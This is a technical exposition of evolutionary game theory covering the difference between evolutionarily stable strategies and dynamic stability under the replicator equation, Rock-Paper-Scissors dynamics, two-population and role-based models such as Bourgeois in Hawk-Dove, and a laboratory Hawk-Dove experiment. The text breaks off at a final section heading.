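If an ESS p is interior, every population in which all strategies are present converges to it, not only those that start nearby. All strategies earn the same payoff against p, so the growth rate of ln P equals −(x − p)·A(x − p). Doubling the distance from p in any direction multiplies this rate by four, so its sign stays the same. Since the rate is positive near p, it is positive at every other population. Taylor and Jonker wrote that the ESSs they studied in matrix games always recover from large disturbances, provided that no strategy in the ESS disappears. The driving game is a counterexample, because driving on the left is an ESS,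 but if 60% of drivers switch to the right, the rest follow them.

Taylor and Jonker's theorem covered only *regular* ESSs. In a matrix game, an ESS is regular if every strategy it doesn't use earns strictly less against it than the ESS itself does. They defended the restriction on the grounds that almost any small change to the payoffs removes the exceptions. They also showed that the population approaches a regular ESS exponentially fast. The 1979 proof covers all ESSs but doesn't establish how fast the population converges, which can be slower than exponential. In Hawk-Dove with V = C = 2, Hawk is an ESS, but it isn't regular because Dove earns the same as Hawk in a population of Hawks. The share y of Doves obeys ẏ = −y²(1 − y) and takes about 900 units of time to fall from 1% to 0.1%. With C = 1, where Hawk is regular, the same fall takes 4.6 units.

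Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund added at the end of their note that Christopher Zeeman already had an unpublished proof that every ESS is an attractor. Zeeman used the same product P in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) and pointed out two gaps in the note's argument for an ESS that leaves out some strategies. The inequality above closes one, and the existence of a single invasion barrier against all mutants closes the other.

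### A stable mixture that is not an ESS

P is only one possible Lyapunov function, and another may rise near an equilibrium where P does not. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund suggested for this reason that asymptotically stable states might sometimes be a better object of study than ESSs. Taylor and Jonker had already found a game in which the two differ:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
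| **1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 5 | α | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If α lies between −8 and 8.5, there is exactly one interior equilibrium,

p = (17 − 2α, 11, 8 + α)/(36 − α).

To test whether it is an ESS, let u and v be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 in some state x exceed their shares in p. Then

p·Ax − x·Ax = (u − v)² − αv².

If α is negative, this is positive for every x other than p, so p is an ESS. If α is zero or positive, p is not an ESS, because it does no better than mutants with u = v.

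Dynamic stability has a different threshold. Subtracting a constant from each column to make the diagonal zero leaves the dynamic unchanged and gives

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 − α | 2 |
| **2** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **3** | −1 | 4 − α | 0 |

The determinant of this matrix is 27 − 9α. Near p, the replicator equation is approximately linear, with two growth rates whose product is positive. Their sum is the negative of the average payoff at p in the new matrix, and that payoff is (27 − 9α)/(36 − α). Small disturbances therefore die out if α is below 3 and grow if it is above 3. From α = 0 up to 3, p is asymptotically stable but not an ESS.

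Taylor and Jonker explained this with the case α = 1, where p = (15, 11, 9)/35. Suppose a group of mutants enters with 18 users of strategy 1 for every 17 users of strategy 2, and none of strategy 3. Against members of this group, the mutants earn 2.26 on average and the residents 2.24, so the mutants have an advantage. But strategy 2 earns 3.06 against the group and strategy 1 only 1.51. The users of strategy 2 therefore multiply faster, and the group loses its advantage as its composition shifts away from 18:17. The population turns away from the mutants' mixture and circles p. Close to p, each full turn takes about 5.9 units of time and reduces the distance from p by nearly four fifths.

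The group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members gave up some of their offspring to the others. Taylor and Jonker called this "concerted action" and argued that dynamic stability is the right concept if animals cannot do it. They still expected biologists to use the ESS, because it is easier to check, it requires no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth, and the games in the biological literature mostly had enough ESSs to account for what people observed.

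Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in games where both players always receive the same payoff, the ESSs are exactly the asymptotically stable states and exactly the strict local maxima of the average payoff. In other games an ESS need not be such a maximum, although Bratus and colleagues state that it always is. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, for example, the average payoff is 1 − 2h², which falls as the share h of Hawks rises, so it has no peak at the ESS.

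### The Rock-Paper-Scissors family

At α = 3 the linear approximation does not settle whether p is stable. This is the game in which Taylor and Jonker mistakenly inferred a stable limit cycle, for α just above 3. A standard theorem does guarantee such a cycle if the equilibrium still attracts nearby populations at the threshold itself. Zeeman showed that it does not. When α = 3, p is the equal mixture, and his method yields a quantity that stays constant along every path:

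(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₃)¹¹ / (x₁³ x₂² x₃⁶).

The function has its minimum at p and is constant along closed loops around p. All the loops therefore occur at exactly α = 3. When α is between 3 and 4, every path that starts in the interior away from p spirals out towards the edges of the triangle.

For α between 1 and 4, the game is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, since strategy 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. With zeros on the diagonal, every game of this kind has the form

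| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −a₂ | b₃ |
| **2** | b₁ | 0 | −a₃ |
| **3** | −a₁ | b₂ | 0 |

where each a is the cost of a loss and each b the reward for a win. The determinant is

b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃,

the product of the rewards minus the product of the costs. There is always one interior equilibrium, and Zeeman proved that the sign of the determinant decides what happens around it. If it is positive, every interior path converges to the equilibrium. If it is zero, every other interior path is a closed loop. If it is negative, every other interior path moves out to the boundary.

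| Rewards b₁, b₂, b₃ | Costs a₁, a₂, a₃ | Determinant | Interior paths | ESS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | spiral inwards | yes |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | spiral inwards | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | closed loops | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | −7 | spiral outwards | no |

The row with rewards 3, 2 and 2 is Taylor and Jonker's game with α = 2. The row with every entry equal to 1 is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, which is zero-sum and lies on the border between inward and outward spirals.

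The ESS condition is stricter because it applies to each pair of strategies separately. The equilibrium is an ESS only if the winner in every pair gains more than the loser loses, and the square roots of the three differences between gain and loss could be the sides of a triangle. In Taylor and Jonker's game with α = 2, strategy 3 gains 2 by beating strategy 2, which loses 3, so the condition fails. If the gain and the loss are the same for every pair, evolutionary and dynamic stability coincide, because the equilibrium is an ESS whenever the gain exceeds the loss, which is also when the determinant is positive.

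The condition on square roots appears in the 1979 note, for a hypercycle of three molecules. In this game, the payoff for a loss is zero and the payoffs for wins are the rates at which the molecules help one another. The mixture always attracts every interior state, but if two of the rates are 1, the mixture is an ESS only if the third is less than 4.

When paths spiral outwards, the population comes close to being all of one type, then all of the type that beats it, and so on round the triangle. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite this as the simplest case in which a Nash equilibrium does not describe where the population goes. The time-averaged shares never settle down either, but keep moving round a smaller triangle inside the triangle of states. Under the best-response dynamic, the population itself converges to this smaller triangle.

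### Zeeman's classification

Zeeman wanted to list all the patterns of paths the replicator equation can produce. He counted two games as equivalent if stretching the set of states, without tearing it, turns the paths of one into those of the other. He called a game *stable* if sufficiently small changes in its payoffs always give an equivalent game. Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors is not stable in this sense, because even a tiny change in the reward for winning turns its loops into spirals.

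The original model of animal conflict is not stable either. Zeeman reported that Retaliator was only a weak attractor in a version with four strategies. When he altered the payoffs to make the game stable, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but so did a mixture of Hawks and Bullies like the one in the 1973 table. He thought this mixture might be relevant to the evolution of pecking orders.

With two strategies there are three stable patterns: both strategies coexist, one always wins, or the winner depends on the starting point. For three strategies Zeeman found 19, counting a pattern and its time reversal as one. Five have an interior attractor, four have an interior rest point that attracts along some directions and repels along others, and ten have no interior rest point. He conjectured that the list was complete, which required that no limit cycle surround an interior attractor. He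 proved this for Rock-Paper-Scissors, but his proof for the other four patterns with an interior attractor was incomplete. Josef Hofbauer removed this difficulty in 1981 by translating the replicator dynamic into the Lotka-Volterra equation, which rules out limit cycles in every game with three strategies. With four strategies there are 114 patterns for the edges alone, again counting reversals once.

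One of the 19 patterns shows a further difference between an ESS and other attractors. Zeeman's example is

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **2** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The equal mixture is asymptotically stable, but so is a population that uses only strategy 1, because 1 is the unique best reply to itself. A single path divides the interior into the region that leads to the mixture and the region that leads to strategy 1. An interior ESS would attract every path that starts in the interior, so the mixture is not an ESS. Zeeman also interpreted the game as a model of three chemicals, in which the order a chemist adds them determines whether they settle into a lasting mixture or one drives out the other two.

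Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) use the same matrix in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, which attempts a classification for any number of strategies. They study the continuous equation for games with exactly one interior rest point, and express the growth rate of ln P as a quadratic form with a symmetric matrix B. If B is *positive definite*, meaning that the form is positive everywhere except at the rest point, then the rest point is an ESS and attracts the whole interior. If B is negative definite, every path that starts elsewhere in the interior tends to the boundary. They leave open the case in which the form takes both signs.

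Dynamic stability and evolutionary stability can disagree when the form defined by B takes both signs. In Taylor and Jonker's game, the determinant of B is −4α, so this happens for every positive α. Trajectories in this range can spiral inward, form closed loops or spiral outward, and B does not distinguish between these cases. The determinant of the payoff matrix does, but this test only works for games with three strategies.

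### When animals inherit mixed strategies

Taylor and Jonker's mutant group at α = 1 lost its advantage because its two types multiplied at different rates. A single mutant type could avoid this problem if it played strategy 1 with probability 18/35 and strategy 2 with probability 17/35, and its offspring inherited this mixture. If everyone else plays the mixture p, the mutant does as well as a resident against residents and about 0.02 better than a resident against mutants. It spreads from any initial share and eventually replaces p, although it takes about 4,200 units of time to grow from 1% to 10% of the population.

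An ESS resists all mutants of this kind. A strategy p is *strongly stable* if, for every set of inherited pure or mixed strategies that can average to p, the population's average behaviour returns to p after a small disturbance. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit Ross Cressman with proving that the strongly stable strategies are exactly the ESSs.

The central step repeats the 1979 calculation with types in place of pure strategies. Suppose a mix of N types in shares c₁, …, c_N would play p on average. If the current shares are y₁, …, y_N and the average behaviour is x, the logarithm of y₁^(c₁) · … · y_N^(c_N) again grows at the rate p·Ax − x·Ax. If p is an ESS, this rate is positive whenever x is close to p but not equal to it. Conversely, if p is not an ESS, selection fails to remove some rare mutant from a population of p-players.

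### Separate generations

The convergence theorem fails if the population changes in discrete generations. Taylor and Jonker's example is Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −ε for a tie, where ε is small. The equal mixture is an ESS for every positive ε, so it attracts every interior state under the continuous equation.

In the discrete version, each step is a straight line in the continuous path's current direction. Because the path curves around the equilibrium, the step ends outside the curve. If ε is small, the inward pull is too weak to correct this, and the error accumulates. With ε = 0.1 and a baseline of one offspring per animal, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows by about 13.5% per generation.

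Cressman and Apaloo point out that a large enough baseline makes the ESS stable again, because it shortens the steps. From the linear approximation, the baseline has to exceed

(1 + ε²)/(2ε),

which is 5.05 offspring when ε = 0.1. At a baseline of one, this condition fails for every ε. The ESS conditions do not depend on the baseline at all, so they cannot tell a population that returns to equilibrium from one that spirals away.

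### Loops and chaos with four or more strategies

True limit cycles appear with four strategies. In one example, the strategies form a ring, and each earns 1 against the one before it, −μ against the one opposite and 0 otherwise. Zeeman discusses this game, as do Bratus and colleagues, and it goes back to work on hypercycles by Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues. If μ is between −1 and 0, the equal mixture is an ESS. At μ = 0, it still attracts the whole interior but is no longer an ESS. As μ rises above 0, the mixture becomes unstable and a small stable limit cycle forms around it, which Zeeman compared to the seam on a tennis ball. The cycle grows with μ until it reaches the boundary.

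The change is gradual, unlike in a game with three strategies, where a population that loses its stable mixture has no small loop to settle on. Zeeman suggested that a mixture of four chemicals could turn smoothly into a chemical clock in this way, perhaps a forerunner of the first biological clock.

Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, extend the idea of an ESS from a point to a loop. Earlier attempts used the discrete equation, in which oscillations can occur with only two strategies. This paper uses the continuous equation and so concerns games with at least four strategies. It compares residents, whose behaviour moves round the loop, with mutants whose behaviour also changes over time. At each moment, both face the mutants' average behaviour over the preceding period. The loop is an *oscillatory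 ESS* if the residents earn more than the mutants over a full period.

The definition works only if the mutants' behaviour follows a nearby path of the replicator equation, as it does in the numerical tests by Chakraborty and colleagues. If mutants could vary their behaviour freely, they could add to the loop a small fluctuation that averages to zero over each period. They would then earn exactly as much as the residents, so no loop would qualify. An oscillatory ESS therefore depends more on the dynamic than an ordinary ESS does, since one can check an ordinary ESS from payoffs alone.

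Their main theorem is that every oscillatory ESS is a stable limit cycle. The converse fails, as it does for points. They give two four-strategy games whose payoffs differ only in the third column. Both games have a stable limit cycle, but only one of the cycles is an oscillatory ESS.

With four strategies, a population need not settle into any regular pattern. With three, its path lies on a triangle and cannot cross itself, which rules out chaos. Zeeman did not know whether chaos could occur in games with more strategies. *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (1992), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, gives strong numerical evidence that it can, in the form of a *strange attractor* in a four-strategy game. On such an attractor, the population stays within a limited region but never repeats itself, and small differences between starting points grow. Chakraborty and colleagues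 leave open what evolutionary stability could mean for such a population.

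## Why the dynamic is followed only on symmetric profiles

The replicator equation for a symmetric game keeps track of a single list of shares, x, although every contest has two players. One list is enough under three assumptions:

- The game is symmetric.
- Both players come from the same population.
- Neither player can tell whether it is the row player or the column player, so its behaviour cannot depend on this.

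Both players therefore choose with the probabilities in x, and random pairing makes their choices independent, so the profile is always (x, x). When selection changes x, it changes both players' strategies at once, so the profile moves along the diagonal. With three strategies, describing a point on the diagonal takes two numbers instead of the four needed for a general profile.

This conclusion follows from how the model forms pairs, not from evidence that opponents tend to behave alike. Two neighbours who play Rock-Paper-Scissors every evening need not use the same strategy. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that differences between opponents are even more pronounced in nature than in parlour games and sports, where a coin toss or a return match often evens them out. In nature, for example, owners meet intruders, and parents compete with their offspring. A model without roles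 therefore suits only some contests.

### Two populations

Suppose that row players come from a population in state x and column players from a separate one in state y, and that each animal meets only members of the other population. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, the replicator equation becomes a pair of equations:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

ẏⱼ = yⱼ[(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By].

A strategy still grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average in its own population, but that payoff now depends on the other population. In a symmetric game Bᵀ = A, and the second equation becomes

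ẏⱼ = yⱼ[(Ax)ⱼ − y·Ax].

When x = y, the two equations give the same rates of change, so a path that starts on the diagonal stays on it. The diagonal is therefore *invariant*. Both equations reduce to the single-population equation there.

Invariance requires both populations to adapt at the same speed. If one learns faster, populations that start alike soon differ. Even at equal speeds, invariance applies only to populations that start exactly alike. Those that start almost alike may become more or less similar, depending on the game.

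### Hawk-Dove with two populations

Take Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, and let h and k be the shares of Hawks in the two populations. The equations are

ḣ = h(1 − h)(1 − 2k),

k̇ = k(1 − k)(1 − 2h).

On the diagonal, where h = k, the populations approach the equal mixture of Hawks and Doves, as a single population does. Off the diagonal, the odds of meeting a Hawk are h/(1 − h) in the row population and k/(1 − k) in the column population. The first grows at the rate 1 − 2k and the second at the rate 1 − 2h, so the ratio of the first to the second grows at the rate 2(h − k). If the row population starts with more Hawks, this rate is positive, and the ratio keeps growing until nearly all row players are Hawks and nearly all column players are Doves. If the column population starts with more Hawks, the ratio shrinks until nearly all column players are Hawks and nearly all row players are Doves.

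The equal mixture is thus a *saddle*, a rest point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Suppose the two populations start with 51% and 49% Hawks. Their Hawk shares then always add up to 100%, and the smaller share follows the single-population equation with its sign reversed. The two populations therefore take 11.0 units of time to reach 99% and 1% Hawks, the same time a single population takes to go from 1% to 49%.

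In the long run, each Hawk earns 2 and each Dove earns 0. The average of 1 is twice what everyone earns at the mixture, because Hawks no longer fight each other. Having one population all Hawks and the other all Doves is a strict Nash equilibrium of the same game, but a single population without roles cannot reach it because it lies off the diagonal. In the driving game, the two populations instead move toward the diagonal. If one has more left-hand drivers than the other, the gap in the odds shrinks, and two populations that start almost alike end up driving on the same side.

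### A laboratory comparison

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on the same people with the same payoffs. Two Hawks earned 0 each, two Doves earned 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. These payoffs correspond to V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 added to every entry, so the mixed equilibrium is two thirds Hawks.

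The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave every student a random starting choice between two neutrally labelled options, A and B, and students could then switch as often as they liked while watching their earnings change. In ten periods, each student played against everyone else in the session at once and earned the average payoff. In the other ten, each student played only against the other half of the group. Half the sessions began with one kind of matching and half with the other. The instructions mentioned both kinds, but the students never learned which was in force, and the screen looked the same for both.

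The table compares the predictions with estimates for the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when earnings are equal.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of Hawks** | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| **Gap between the two halves** | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
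| **Efficiency** | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Under one-population matching, the division into halves means nothing to the players, and the predicted gap of 21 points is the average difference that chance would produce between two groups of six. The results match the theory closely. Under two-population matching, the halves moved apart as predicted, although one had to accept 3 while the other earned 15. They had not separated completely after two minutes, but the gap was still widening. An earlier experiment by Friedman gave much weaker support. In its two-population games, play came within one person of the predicted split in only 14% of cases. Oprea and colleagues suggest that its 10 to 16 rounds of simultaneous choices were too few.

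The experiment gives less support to the replicator equation itself. In Hawk-Dove, many other rules make the same broad predictions, provided that the strategy with the higher payoff always gains. Under all of these rules, if one population starts above two thirds Hawks and the other below, the first becomes all Hawks. The replicator equation also predicts that if both start on the same side of two thirds, the one with more Hawks becomes all Hawks.

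The random starting choices made it possible to test this. When these choices put one half above two thirds and the other below, as at the end of the previous period, the same arrangement returned in 17 of 19 cases. When they reversed it, the old arrangement returned in only 9 of 20, so the starting point mattered. When both halves started on the same side of two thirds but the random choices favoured the previously dovish half, the old arrangement still returned in 10 of 11 cases, contrary to the replicator prediction. However, the sample is small, and habit may have outweighed a small difference in starting shares, since the students stayed in the same half from one period to the next.

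Another departure came at the start of the two-population periods, when the share of Hawks jumped in both halves before it fell. Oprea and colleagues interpret this as a vendetta that fades as it becomes costly.

In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq study two populations of unequal strength and argue that this inequality need not make coordination worse. It does make the game asymmetric, so two populations that start with equal shares of Hawks may not keep equal shares.

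### Contests with a label

Even opponents from a single population can behave differently if they can tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith showed this in 1974 for the war of attrition, in which the more persistent animal wins a prize worth v and both lose more the longer the contest lasts. He observed that rational players would toss a coin and have the loser leave at once, and he asked whether selection could produce something equivalent.

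Suppose that in every contest one animal sees the label A and the other sees B. Each animal sees both labels equally often, and the label affects neither the prize nor the costs. Consider the strategy "persist up to a cost M if A, give up at once if B", where M is greater than v. Contests between two animals that use it end at once, and each animal wins half of them, so each earns v/2 on average.

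A mutant that ignores the label and always persists up to a cost m does worse. Half of its opponents leave at once, which gives it v. If m is less than M, the other half outlast it and it loses m, so its average is v/2 − m/2. If m is greater than M, it outlasts them too, but wins v at a cost of M, so its average is v − M/2, which is less than v/2 because M exceeds v.

The exponential mixture is stable when there are no labels, but it can be invaded when there are. Everyone earns 0 against it, including a mutant that follows the label, so the stability condition compares what the two strategies earn against the mutant. The exponential mixture earns ve^(−M/v), which is less than 0.37v, while the mutant earns 0.5v. Mutants that follow the label therefore spread. The opposite rule, "give up if A, persist if B", works just as well, and whichever rule is established first will last.

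Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out a weakness in this argument. The convention is stable only if fighting an A-animal would be costly enough, but B-animals never stay to fight. Two A-animals with different values of M therefore earn the same payoff, and selection does not keep M high. This is the same kind of tie as between Retaliator and Mouse. If M drifts below v, a mutant that persists in role B wins v at a cost of only M, and the convention breaks down.

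### The Bourgeois strategy

Maynard Smith and Parker applied the idea to Hawk-Dove. Let each animal be the owner of a territory in half of its contests and an intruder in the other half. The *Bourgeois* strategy is to play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and *anti-Bourgeois* is the reverse. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoffs are:

| | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois | against anti-Bourgeois |
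|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Bourgeois** | −½ | 1½ | 1 | 0 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | −½ | 1½ | 0 | 1 |

Bourgeois earns 1 against itself, and every other strategy earns less against it, so it is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. The same is true of anti-Bourgeois. The equal mixture of Hawk and Dove is still an equilibrium, since every strategy earns ½ against it. But it is no longer an ESS, because a Bourgeois mutant earns 1 against Bourgeois, while the mixture earns only ½ against Bourgeois.

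A new convention spreads slowly at first because its advantage comes only from meetings between mutants. If a share b of the population is Bourgeois and the rest is half Hawks and half Doves, b grows according to ḃ = b²(1 − b)/2. The Bourgeois share takes about 205 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%.

Animals play Hawk in half of their contests both in a Bourgeois population and at the equal mixture, so the frequency of each behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two populations. However, two Hawks meet in a quarter of all contests at the mixture and never in the Bourgeois population.

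### Does ownership settle real contests?

Maynard Smith's 1974 paper gives an example from Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. He then let the second male in, and that male left the pair alone. Later Kummer reversed the two males' roles and used another female, and again the male let in second held back. A difference in strength between the males could explain one of these results but not both.

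*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) reports that animals from sea urchins to mammals are more likely to win contests in places where they arrived first. It is less clear whether a convention explains this, because owners often differ from intruders in other ways. They may hold territories because they are stronger, or value a territory more because they have invested in it. Some researchers have suggested that a butterfly in a patch of sunlight has an advantage because it has warmed up, but others dispute this.

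Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real asymmetry has no effect at all on strength or on the value of winning. They claimed that a contest can end without a fight even when there are no such effects. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith went further and called differences in value usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest without them. But a contest that a convention could settle may instead be settled by strength, and when owners are also stronger, both explanations predict that owners win.

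In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) objects that the model treats V and C as fixed. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an intruder that gives way will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by risking its life. The true value of C is then close to zero, so V exceeds C and Bourgeois is not an ESS. Grafen calls this the *desperado effect*. It arises whenever a convention would make some animals lose for the rest of their lives. Deference to older animals does not have this effect, because a young animal that gives way can win when it is older.

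Grafen accepts that Bourgeois may be stable in speckled wood butterflies, which compete for short-lived patches of sunlight. But he suggests that even there, intruders may only be checking whether a patch is free and leaving if it isn't. Observers would then record many victories for owners, although the intruders never wanted a fight.

Kokko and colleagues reply that an owner about to lose its territory has as much at stake as the intruder, so desperation alone does not predict which of them will be more aggressive. In their model, the number of animals without territories, the death rate and the supply of vacancies all depend on how much the population fights. Full respect for ownership is stable if fighting is dangerous and owners often die of other causes, because an intruder then does better to wait for a vacancy. The anti-Bourgeois outcome is also stable whenever full respect is, but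 a population that starts with no respect for ownership is most likely to evolve partial or complete respect.

This answers the theoretical objection better than the empirical one. Kokko and colleagues also reviewed the experiments and found them inconclusive, partly because many could not separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome of the contest.

### Building roles into the strategies

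The population in the Bourgeois model is also on the diagonal, but of a larger game. Each animal has one of four strategies, each specifying what to play as owner and as intruder, and both opponents come from the same population. The outcome "owner Hawk, intruder Dove" is off the diagonal in the original game, but in the larger game it results from the symmetric profile in which both animals use Bourgeois.

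Any two-player game can be made symmetric in this way. Chance puts a player in the row role with probability p and in the column role with probability 1 − p. (Von Neumann used a similar device for zero-sum games.) A strategy is a pair (i, j), meaning "use i in the row role and j in the column role", and its payoff against (k, l) is

p·aᵢₗ + (1 − p)·bₖⱼ.

Hofbauer and Sigmund call this the symmetrized version of the game. If one role has n strategies and the other has m, the symmetrized game has nm. Its population states therefore contain more information than those of the two-population model. Let zᵢⱼ be the share of animals with the strategy (i, j). Summing zᵢⱼ over j gives xᵢ, the frequency of behaviour i in the row role, and summing over i gives yⱼ. Different populations can have the same x and y. For example, equal numbers of Hawks and Doves produce the same frequencies in each role as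 equal numbers of Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois.

The average payoff of (i, j) is the sum of one part that depends on i and another that depends on j:

p(Ay)ᵢ + (1 − p)(Bᵀx)ⱼ.

The combined payoff of (i, j) and (k, l) therefore equals that of (i, l) and (k, j), and under the replicator equation the quantity

zᵢⱼzₖₗ/(zᵢₗzₖⱼ)

never changes. In Hawk-Dove, it is the share of Hawks times the share of Doves, divided by the share of Bourgeois times the share of anti-Bourgeois. If it equals 1, an animal's behaviour as owner carries no information about its behaviour as intruder, and zᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ. These states form an invariant surface, and on it x and y obey

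ẋᵢ = p·xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

ẏⱼ = (1 − p)·yⱼ[(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By].

When p = ½, this is the two-population equation at half speed. A single population with roles can behave exactly like two separate populations, but only on this surface. Elsewhere, the result depends on the game. In Hawk-Dove, either Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois still takes over from almost every starting point with all four types present. In a game with the payoffs of Matching Pennies, the surface contains closed loops. Away from it, paths generally spiral inwards if the constant quantity is on one side of 1 and outwards if it is on the other. Two populations with the same behaviour in each role can therefore evolve differently if individual animals combine those behaviours differently.

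Researchers also use a replicator equation with two roles when a game's rules give the players different roles. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied people who took turns deciding whether to end a game and take the larger share of a growing sum. They used this kind of equation to explain why people continued for longer when the last step offered an equal split.

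### Why roles rule out mixed strategies

In Hawk-Dove, adding roles replaced the mixed ESS with two pure ones. *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, working paper 1978, published as an article in 1980) showed more generally that no ESS can be mixed if two opponents always have different roles.

To see why, suppose that residents mix between two behaviours as owners, and that a mutant always uses one of them as owner but behaves like a resident as intruder. Both behaviours must earn the same against residents, so the mutant does as well as a resident. The stability condition then requires residents to do better than mutants against a mutant. But owners meet only intruders, so the mutant's behaviour as owner never meets itself. Since mutants and residents behave identically as intruders, they also earn the same against a mutant, and the condition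 fails.

Without roles, the Hawk-Dove mixture is stable because mutants that are too aggressive run into each other. With roles, aggressive owners never meet each other, provided that two opponents cannot both take themselves for the owner. If animals sometimes mistake their role, mutants may meet opponents that behave as they do, and Maynard Smith and Parker expected escalated fights in such cases.

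Geritz (2011) proves the slightly stronger result that every ESS of this kind is a strict Nash equilibrium, so finding one does not require checking mixtures. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects the result with Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which an outside signal recommends a choice to each player and neither gains by deviating. If roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of play ESSs produce are exactly the strict correlated equilibria that treat both players alike. Ownership is such a signal in the Bourgeois population, recommending Hawk to the owner and Dove to the intruder.

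Selten's theorem has a counterpart in the two-population replicator equation, which Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, credits to Ethan Akin. Describe each population by the logarithms of the ratios between its shares,

uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/xₙ) and vⱼ = ln(yⱼ/yₘ).

By the rule for ratios, uᵢ changes at the rate (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₙ, which depends only on the second population. Likewise, the rate of change of vⱼ depends only on the first. No coordinate affects its own rate of change, so by a standard theorem the flow preserves volume. A cloud of starting points in these coordinates may stretch in one direction and shrink in another as it moves, but its volume stays the same.

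The flow preserves volume in these coordinates, so there can be no attractor in the interior, which would have to shrink the volume of a set of states around it. Corners can still attract because they are infinitely far away in these coordinates. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the asymptotically stable rest points of the two-population equation are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, as are the ESSs of games with roles.

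Volume conservation is specific to this equation. Maynard Smith's version divides each population's rates of change by that population's average payoff. Because the two averages differ, this changes the paths as well as the speeds. Hofbauer notes that this version shrinks volumes, and that interior equilibria of zero-sum games then attract every interior state.

One population and two behave especially differently near an interior equilibrium p of a symmetric game. Suppose a small deviation w from p changes at the rate Mw in a single population, where M is a matrix. If two populations both deviate by w, they are on the diagonal and w again changes at the rate Mw. If one deviates by w and the other by −w, then w changes at the rate −Mw, which is the same motion backwards in time. Any deviation that shrinks exponentially along the diagonal is therefore matched by one across it that grows at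 the same rate.

This happened in Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, where a gap between the populations doubles every 1.4 units of time, the same time a single population takes to halve its distance from equilibrium. It also happens in Rock-Paper-Scissors when the reward for winning exceeds the cost of losing: the equal mixture attracts a single population but is unstable for two. If the cost exceeds the reward, the mixture repels a single population and is also unstable for two. If they are equal, the game is zero-sum and the mixture neither attracts nor repels to first order in either model. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that an isolated interior equilibrium can be stable for two populations only in zero-sum games and their rescaled versions.

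## Symmetric zero-sum games under the replicator dynamic

In a symmetric zero-sum game the average payoff x·Ax is zero in every population state, so the replicator equation loses its last term. Biggar and Shames write it as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ,

so a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, the equations are

ẋ₁ = x₁(x₃ − x₂), ẋ₂ = x₂(x₁ − x₃), ẋ₃ = x₃(x₂ − x₁).

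The term x₁x₂ appears twice, with a minus sign for Rock and a plus sign for Paper, so Paper's share gains exactly what Rock's share loses from their encounters. The same is true of every other pair. *Coexistence and Survival in Conservative Lotka-Volterra Networks* (Knebel, Krüger and colleagues, 2013) derives the equation from such encounters between species, in which the winner immediately replaces the loser with one of its own offspring.

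The equation also covers some games that are not zero-sum, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofbauer and Sigmund also find it in a model where people copy anyone who earns more than they do. The strategies' shares then follow a zero-sum replicator equation as long as the ranking of payoffs stays the same. In that equation, each strategy earns 1 against every lower-ranked one.

### What the diagonal leaves out

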